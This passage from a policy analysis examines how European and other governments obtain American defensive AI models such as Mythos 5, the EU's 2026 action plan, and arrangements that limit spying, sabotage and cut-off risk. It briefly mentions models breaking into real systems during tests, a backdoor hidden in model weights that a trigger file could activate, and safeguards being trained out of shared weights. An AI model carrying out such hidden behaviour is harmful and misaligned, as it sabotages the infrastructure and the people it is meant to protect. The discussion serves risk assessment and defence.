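Chinese companies are the obvious alternative suppliers. They already provide parts of the AI systems used in several African countries, often more cheaply than Western firms, and in June the Chinese government published a white paper on AI cooperation. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. But a government that switched to Chinese suppliers would still depend on foreign technology, as the Atlantic Council acknowledges.

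Some European governments were already moving sensitive work to local suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company, six months after Palantir announced a three-year renewal. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data while businesses keep buying American technology.

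### The EU's July action plan

On 7 July, a week after the suspension ended, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan includes measures to gain faster access to American models and to reduce dependence on them.

The European Commission and ENISA are to write a "blueprint" for access by the end of 2026. It will set out which European organisations should get advanced security models, how to identify them and what security they need. The Commission complained that AI companies often choose their partners without explaining the criteria. But the blueprint is guidance and places no new obligations on the companies, so Anthropic would not have to change its practices.

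The blueprint should also include contingency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission did not mention the June directive there, though the connection was clear. Elsewhere it warned that Europe could remain a user of systems "made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off". It did not specify what a hospital or power company should do if that happens.

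ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure platform for testing the models, also by the end of the year. Operators of critical infrastructure will be able to see how a model scans for flaws, repairs them or responds to an attack in "cyber ranges", simulated copies of real systems where a mistake will not cut off anyone's electricity. Participants will pay their own costs and bring their own access to a model, so the platform cannot help an operator that Anthropic or Washington has refused access.

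The Commission also told operators to start using already available AI, particularly open-source models, to detect flaws and attacks. It plans a campaign to match the maintainers of important open-source programs with sponsors who can offer staff or AI tools. It also plans a competition to build a European system that helps repair flaws. For sensitive uses, including defence, it wants Europe to have its own "sovereign" AI.

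The money available is far below what that last aim requires. The Commission estimates that frontier AI would take hundreds of billions of euros in investment, most of it private. It lists about €200 million from its research and digital programmes for AI-related security technology by the end of the current EU budget period.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, called the plan a patchwork of existing tools and new initiatives, and wrote that Brussels could offer little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. Virkkunen confirmed that no new law would accompany it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe's real dependence was on the infrastructure behind AI models, and that Europe had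 too few frontier AI companies.

The criticism is mostly fair, but the testing platform could be more useful than it sounds. Europe made its first decisions about Huawei after operators had built the company's equipment into their networks. This time, operators may be able to measure how often a model makes harmful mistakes before they connect it to anything important.

### ENISA's access in September

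Bertuzzi also reported in July that ENISA had already gained restricted access to Mythos, but this was premature. On 1 July the Commission had said that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which the agency may use only for defence. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had two OpenAI models by then, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the British institute did not either, so this does not show that Anthropic was treating the EU worse than Britain, a closer American ally.

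Mythos 5 reached ENISA more than three months after Anthropic offered it. GPT-6 Astra arrived about a week after its release, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, since ENISA already had another OpenAI model and presumably had terms in place. The American directive accounts for less than three weeks of Anthropic's delay, though Washington's continuing say over Mythos 5 may explain more of it.

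Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models. It can request access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. AI companies dispute whether those rules apply before a model goes on the market, and Mythos has never been on general sale. The Commission has not said whether the new powers made any difference. They allow it to examine a model for risks, but not to make Anthropic let a Spanish water company use Mythos to protect itself.

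On 9 September, the day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic published its assessment of how Mythos 5 and other models broke into real systems during tests. The Commission evidently did not see the findings as a reason to avoid the model. If anything, an agency that must advise others on the risks has more reason to test it.

### Testing, scanning code and live use

In 2026, "access" to defensive AI could mean testing a model's capabilities, using it to search one's own code, or connecting it to the live systems that run a hospital or a power grid. Testing need not involve any of a government's own systems, and only connecting the model to live systems gives it deep access.

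| Organisation | Model | Use described publicly |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Testing before release |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra | Testing |
| Project Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview | Scanning their own code and, in many cases, writing fixes |
| NATO | Member of Project Glasswing | No details |
| Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, BBVA | GPT-5.5 | Access, but no details of use |
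| BNP Paribas, a French bank | Mistral's models | Preparing for a new generation of security models |

None of these entries describes a government, bank or utility outside the United States that lets an American model act alone on a live network. Some organizations may have gone further than they have disclosed. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can help with simulated attacks and automated detection and response, and a telecoms company has little reason to announce which AI monitors its traffic.

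The evidence is also mostly European. The list of countries in Project Glasswing includes India, Japan and South Korea, but it does not name any organisations there or describe what they did. No African or Gulf country is among the 14 listed, although the list is incomplete.

BNP Paribas came closest to refusing American defensive AI, though it had not turned down an American offer. The bank expanded its partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, while Europe was still waiting for Mythos, and The Next Web attributed the project to that standoff. The clearest refusals in 2026 came from the American side. Anthropic kept EU bodies out of Project Glasswing for its first two months, and the US government then cut off every foreign user of the newest models.

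### Fear of exclusion and the missing request for deep access

These events suggest that governments feared being left without American defensive AI more than they feared being spied on through it. The reaction had no parallel in the Kaspersky case. European politicians publicly campaigned for access, the Commission sent officials to the United States to ask for it, and the suspension provoked complaints that Washington had taken the models away.

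ENISA's dealings with OpenAI also support this reading. OpenAI is subject to the same American surveillance laws as Anthropic, so if fear of those laws had been the main obstacle, ENISA would probably have been slow to accept OpenAI's models as well, but it wasn't.

But governments showed this enthusiasm for uses that carried little risk of spying or sabotage. ENISA advises governments and companies rather than running infrastructure, so it can test a model on practice systems and public code without exposing secrets. Project Glasswing's partners mostly used the model to scan code, and could ignore its recommendations. A state can be eager for both uses and still refuse to let the same model reconfigure its hospitals' networks. When the talks did touch on access to the EU's own systems, officials treated it as a matter for negotiation, before they had seen any misuse.

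The action plan also suggests that the Commission still worries about who controls its software. The Commission wants operators to try models in simulated systems first, and wants European AI for the most sensitive work. It also has industrial reasons for favouring European suppliers.

The governments most likely to distrust American AI had no chance to refuse Anthropic's Mythos, because nobody offered it to China, Russia or Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Financial Times in April that he was keen to share it with the governments of American allies. Anthropic mostly chose partners from countries that were likely to accept, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence of how suspicious governments are.

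Both readings can be right about different uses. In 2026 allied governments clearly wanted American models to test and to search code with, even after Washington had shown that it could withdraw them overnight. There is much less evidence that they want the models on live infrastructure, where an American company would be asking for the kind of access that Kaspersky had. The Commission's testing platform should provide some evidence when European operators have tried the models on copies of their systems and have to decide whether to connect them to the real ones.

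## Arrangements that reduce how much a recipient must trust the supplier

A recipient state has options between refusing a foreign supplier's AI and giving it deep access. It could take only the AI's findings, run the model on its own territory or machines, approve every change, add a supplier from another country, or demand a promise that the service will continue. None of these addresses all three risks of spying, sabotage and cut-off, and most sacrifice some protection.

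The table compares each arrangement with a model hosted abroad that acts alone on a live network. The ratings are rough judgements, because hardly anyone has tried these arrangements with the most capable models.

| Arrangement | Spying | Sabotage | Cut-off | Protection given up | Supplier's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and patches only | Much lower for public code, less so for private code | Lower | Lower | Response to attacks under way | Its home government can no longer exploit the flaws |
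| Hosted model in the recipient's territory | Somewhat lower | Little change | Little change | Little | Theft of the weights |
| Weights on isolated machines | Much lower | Somewhat lower | Much lower at first | The newest models and warnings from elsewhere | Theft, and misuse that it can't see or stop |
| Local approval of every change | Little change | Lower if staff keep up | No change | Speed | Blame for delays |
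| Suppliers from two countries | Higher | Lower if each checks the other | Much lower | Little, if both are good | A rival studies its work |
| Promise against cut-off | No change | No change | Somewhat lower | None | A conflict with the law at home |

### Findings and patches

A supplier that sends only a list of flaws and suggested repairs never connects to the recipient's systems. The American exemption for Kaspersky's informational services follows the same logic, and Anthropic already works this way with open-source software. Microsoft does something similar with information about attackers. *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), describes a free programme that sends briefings and early warnings to governments in 27 European countries.

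A patch is code, so a hostile supplier could hide a new flaw in one. But a patch may be only 20 lines long, and a state can inspect 20 lines far more thoroughly than British inspectors could inspect a Huawei base station. The supplier could also leave a flaw out of its findings. If it stopped sending them altogether, the patches already in place would keep working.

The main loss is round-the-clock monitoring of the network. A list of flaws in the code won't stop an intruder who has a stolen password. The recipient also needs engineers to install the repairs.

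The supplier gives away no technology under this arrangement. Its home government may lose something, because its spies can't exploit a flaw once everyone has fixed it. That gives the government a reason to withhold some findings.

### Where the model runs

Microsoft's commitments to Europe are the most developed attempt to make an American service less foreign. When Microsoft announced them in April 2025, European customers could already keep their data in the region. By April 2026 it had extended this to Copilot, its AI assistant. In France, a joint venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange offers Microsoft's cloud services under French control. In Germany, Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, is building a cloud for the public sector with German data centres and staff.

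Local staff make it harder for an employee in the United States to copy a customer's data. A separate local owner may also weaken a US legal demand for the data, since the CLOUD Act covers data that a provider controls. But Microsoft still writes the software and its updates, so the risk of sabotage hardly changes.

Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. Microsoft lets customers hold their own keys, but a model can't search code that stays encrypted. The company also sells "confidential computing", which it says prevents anyone but the customer, including Microsoft, from accessing data while it is in use. The customer would then have to trust the chip that enforces this.

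The location of the servers did not protect customers from the June 2026 suspension. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that businesses using Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic and not to the platforms. Hosting a model in Frankfurt, for example, makes little difference if the developer can switch it off remotely. Hosting abroad also creates a new risk for the developer, because the host country's police or spies can get to the machines that hold the weights.

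A state that has the weights can run the model on machines with no outside connection, so the model can't send data abroad and nobody there can switch it off. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel write that Microsoft's customers can run AI models on their own hardware, even when it is completely disconnected. But no developer is publicly known to have given a foreign government the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

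A developer that gives a state its model's weights can't monitor how the state uses the model or take it back, and *Sovereign by necessity* notes that people who have the weights can train the safeguards out. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay by Michel Justen on what the United States might offer other countries, treats frontier weights as a transfer of power as well as a benefit. Justen suggests that it would be safer to share narrow models built for one job or general models one to three generations old.

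An older model could still find many flaws. But in June the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the best American ones, so a hospital defended by a year-old model might face attackers with a better one.

Isolation protects less against sabotage, because any behaviour hidden in the weights would remain in the isolated copy. An attacker could activate it by putting the trigger in a file that the model was likely to examine. But the supplier couldn't send new instructions, and the state's own researchers could study the weights.

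### Approval and permissions

If staff have to approve every change, a hostile supplier needs to get a harmful change past them. Approval does not prevent spying, because the AI still has to read the network to propose a change.

Microsoft's Data Guardian requires staff who live in Europe to approve and monitor any remote access by the company's engineers to systems that hold European customers' data, and it records that access in a tamper-evident log. This protects customers against an engineer in Seattle acting alone, but less against Microsoft itself, unless the staff approving the access answer to someone else. An older feature lets customers approve access themselves. Kaspersky offered the United States a stronger arrangement than either, in which an outside reviewer could have blocked its updates, but the offer was rejected.

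Requiring approval causes delay, which a hospital could reduce by approving some actions in advance, such as disconnecting one laptop for an hour. A person would still have to approve anything that is hard to undo or affects patients. A hostile supplier could use the advance approval to disconnect many laptops, so the hospital would also need to limit how many can be disconnected.

#### The Windows kernel

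Microsoft's redesign of Windows limits the damage that a security product can do by mistake. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the new platform for selected vendors that July, and the finished platform followed in November 2026. According to Microsoft, Windows can now recover if a security product's rule causes a problem during start-up. This would have helped a great deal during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

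SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that vendors in Microsoft's antivirus programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results. Vendors should therefore be able to stop a faulty update after it reaches a few thousand machines instead of several million.

Vendors don't have to move their software out of the kernel, and Microsoft's own Defender will only be in preview on the new platform in early 2027. Many hospitals will probably still run security drivers in the kernel at the end of that year.

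The redesign does little for a government worried about a hostile vendor, because the vendor keeps its deep access. The new platform also gives Microsoft a larger role. A European government that chose Bitdefender, which is Romanian, or ESET, which is Slovak, to avoid American security software would be relying on an American interface as well as an American operating system. The platform would be more useful to a government that distrusts a vendor if customers could let a product watch programs without letting it stop them, much as a phone's owner can deny an app access to the camera.

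### Suppliers from two countries

A second supplier helps most against the risk of losing service. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of withdrawing its service in a given year. If the two decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if each also has a 5% chance of spying, the chance that at least one spies is nearly 10%. Adding a supplier therefore makes sense where losing the service would be worse than being spied on.

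A state can limit the extra exposure by showing the second supplier only the changes that the first one proposes. For example, an American model might write a patch for a power company, and a Chinese model might check it. The American supplier would have to accept that a rival could study its patches.

ENISA's arrangement still relies on a single country, since both of its suppliers are American. Britain's short-lived 35% cap on Huawei came closer to avoiding this, because it forced operators to have a supplier from another country.

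A state has few supplier countries to choose from. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China. A state that wants suppliers in two countries must therefore use Chinese AI or accept a weaker model. *Sovereign by necessity* also warns that a frontier power could demand limits on cooperation with China as a condition of continued access, so the state may not be free to use Chinese AI.

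### Promises against cut-off

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, it would contest the order, in court if necessary. By April 2026 this promise was a binding part of its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Microsoft also promised to keep a back-up copy of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners a legal right to use the copy if a court forced Microsoft to suspend the services. Microsoft's 2026 update describes a new partnership with Delos Cloud to keep services running in a crisis, but doesn't mention the Swiss copy.

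Microsoft's commitments to contest demands from the American government and to let a partner have its code are better than a general statement of good intentions. Microsoft has sued that government several times, and it would now break a contract if it complied without contesting the demand. A partner with the code could keep the existing service running for some time, if it had enough engineers who understood it.

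But the promise covers only contracts with national governments and the Commission, so a private hospital or power company may not have it, and the International Criminal Court would not. It also applies only to Microsoft's own cloud operations, not to another company's model that customers reach through them. Lawsuits also take time. Anthropic had to obey the American directive on the evening it arrived, and a court victory months later would not have helped a hospital that had lost its defences that night.

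Most states lack even these arrangements. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, middle powers are adopting foreign models for military use, often without adequate protection if the supplier withdraws them.

A treaty would bind the frontier power's government, which makes more sense than binding the vendor, since governments are likely to order the most serious cut-offs. But treaties are hard to enforce. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

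### A worked example

Suppose a state is deciding whether to give a foreign supplier's AI full access to its critical infrastructure or to take only findings and patches. All the numbers in this example are invented and represent losses per year in arbitrary units.

| | Full access | Findings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack losses avoided | 40 | 25 |
| Expected cost of spying | 10 (5% of 200) | 4 |
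| Expected cost of sabotage | 10 (1% of 1,000) | 2 |
| Expected cost of cut-off | 5 (10% of 50) | 2 |
| **What remains** | **15** | **17** |
| **What remains if sabotage is five times as likely** | **−25** | **9** |

Full access avoids 15 more units of attack losses than findings alone, but it adds 17 units of expected cost. That two-unit difference is too small to favor either option, because every input is a guess. The last row is more informative. If the chance of sabotage is 5%, its expected cost under full access rises from 10 to 50, and the state would be better off without the AI. Under findings alone, the cost rises only from 2 to 10, and the AI is still worth having.

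With the other numbers unchanged, full access is better than findings alone only if the yearly chance of sabotage is below 0.75%, and above 2.5% it is worse than using no AI. There is no public case of a security vendor deliberately sabotaging its customers, so a state can't tell from past experience whether the chance is below 0.75% or above 2.5%. A cautious state would therefore start with findings alone, because a wrong guess would then do much less harm.

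Full access can still be the better choice. In the example, if attacks became so frequent that full access avoided 60 units and findings avoided 30, full access would have a net benefit of 35 and findings 22. Ukraine was in a similar position in 2022, when Russian missiles posed a much greater risk than relying on an American company, and it let Microsoft help move critical government data and services to data centres elsewhere in Europe.

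Several assumptions matter:

- The recipient installs the patches. If a shortage of engineers reduced the losses avoided from 25 to less than 23, full access would come out ahead at the original risk.
- The supplier's intentions don't depend on the arrangement. In practice, deep access might tempt a government that would otherwise have left the state alone.
- Only the average loss counts. A state that couldn't survive a loss of 1,000 should give sabotage more weight than this.
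- The AI makes no mistakes and costs nothing. Harmful errors would count mainly against full access.

### Defensive AI in return for restraint

The frontier power might offer full access on condition that the state gives up developing frontier AI. In the example, the loss from a cut-off was 50, assuming the state could eventually find or build a replacement. Without that option, the loss might be 200. At the same 10% chance of a cut-off, the expected loss rises from 5 to 20, which cancels the 15 units that full access was worth.

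The promise also weakens the state's bargaining position. A supplier whose customer has no alternative can ask for more, such as a vote at the United Nations or a ban on Chinese equipment, and can gain more by threatening to withdraw. If this doubled the chance of a cut-off to 20%, full access would leave the state 20 units worse off than it would be with no AI. Under the same changes, findings alone would still be worth 3 units, down from 17.

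These sums leave out the purpose of the agreement, which is to make frontier AI less dangerous by limiting how many states build it. If that works, every state gains, perhaps by much more than 40 units. But most of this gain comes from other countries' restraint, so a state that stayed outside would get that part too. The defensive AI therefore has to make up for what a state gives up by joining.

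How much a state would lose by promising not to build a frontier AI model varies a great deal. Kenya is unlikely to build one soon and would lose little. Sweden would lose more. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, think it probably can't sustain frontier development alone but could do so with other mid-sized states if they pooled their money, researchers and data centres. New methods let data centres in different countries train one model together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that nobody has shown the newest of these methods working at the largest scale, and that Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI. Even so, the promise would rule out this option. The states that would lose the most are thus the ones that might otherwise build frontier AI, and their agreement matters most.

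Justen warns that if states expect a reward for slowing down, they may speed up their AI programmes first to have more to trade. Waiting is also risky. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a deal in which lagging states let the leaders continue in return for a promise not to develop certain weapons. It argues that the lagging states would be at a massive disadvantage by the time some unforeseen technology appeared. They would then have little to bargain with.

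### Published proposals for an exchange

Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed offering AI in return for cooperation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that commercial developers neglect. One government would find it harder to shut off a supplier that belonged to many states, unless the supplier got its models from that government's companies.

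Later proposals add penalties for staying out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan in which an organisation would certify whether states meet international standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the most advanced chips might go first, or even only, to a partnership of the United States and its allies. Such measures would encourage states to join mostly by penalising those that refuse. They would also make it harder for a state outside the group to rebuild its own AI industry after a cut-off.

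*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a state might come to rely on foreign AI for its public services, after which the supplier's government could threaten to revoke access unless the state adopted certain policies. Dennis and colleagues also doubt that promises would hold, since international commitments often lack strong enforcement. In 2023, for example, only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's long-standing target for foreign aid. They call for "credible assurance mechanisms" but leave the design to future negotiations.

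Justen comes closest to the exchange considered here. In one version, the United States would share narrow AI models that favour defence with rival states, which would credibly commit to stop some high-risk AI development. Justen recognises that a benefit the supplier can easily revoke, such as a hosted model, needs more credibility behind it, and suggests several ways to provide this:

- **Small, reversible steps.** China, for example, might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.
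- **Escrow.** Each side would leave something valuable with a neutral party and lose it by defecting.
- **Outside checks.** An international body would verify that both sides were complying.

The reversible steps address the cut-off problem because they preserve the alternative. They would work less well over time, as idle researchers found other jobs and the chips went out of date. The essay also lists slowing a model down or switching it off among the ways the United States could keep control of what it shared, and these are the powers a recipient would fear. Justen concedes that ordinary commitments may fail altogether if one country's AI becomes so powerful that the country can break them with little consequence to itself.

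*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more equal arrangement, a treaty that would bind the United States and China as well. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than developers used for their best models in 2023. Members would keep access to the benefits of safer AI, and the treaty would deny non-members the chips needed to build dangerous systems. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, which could act only if both agreed. This would protect a smaller state from a decision that only one of the two wanted, but it would not by itself oblige either to keep supplying defensive AI.

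A state with enough leverage can get better terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war over American AI development, and the United States accepts monitoring and possibly gives China its previous generation of models. Most recipient states could not make such a threat.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could make its promises believable, suggests that an agreement among several countries might allow stronger commitments than the United States could make alone. It also lists unsolved technical problems, including how one country could prove to another that its AI systems have the properties it claims. A recipient would need such proof to know that its defensive AI had no hidden limits.

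Nuclear energy offers a partial precedent. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which eligible countries can buy if their usual supply fails for reasons outside their control. An AI equivalent, similar to Microsoft's plan for its code in Switzerland, might hold the weights of a recent defensive model in a third country and release them to the recipient if the supplier cut it off. Because a model might be outdated within a year, whereas reactor fuel keeps for decades, the supplier would have to keep depositing new ones. It would also have to accept that a foreign government could obtain its weights after a quarrel.

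Alternatively, the recipient could maintain the ability to build its own model. An article in Lawfare proposes "AI latency" for Europe, meaning the people, industry and institutions to build a "good enough" model quickly if it suddenly lost access to the best ones. This would reduce the harm from a cut-off and improve the state's bargaining position, and an agreement could allow it by banning only the most advanced systems. The frontier power might still object, because a state that could quickly build its own model after a cut-off might also be able to break the agreement quickly.
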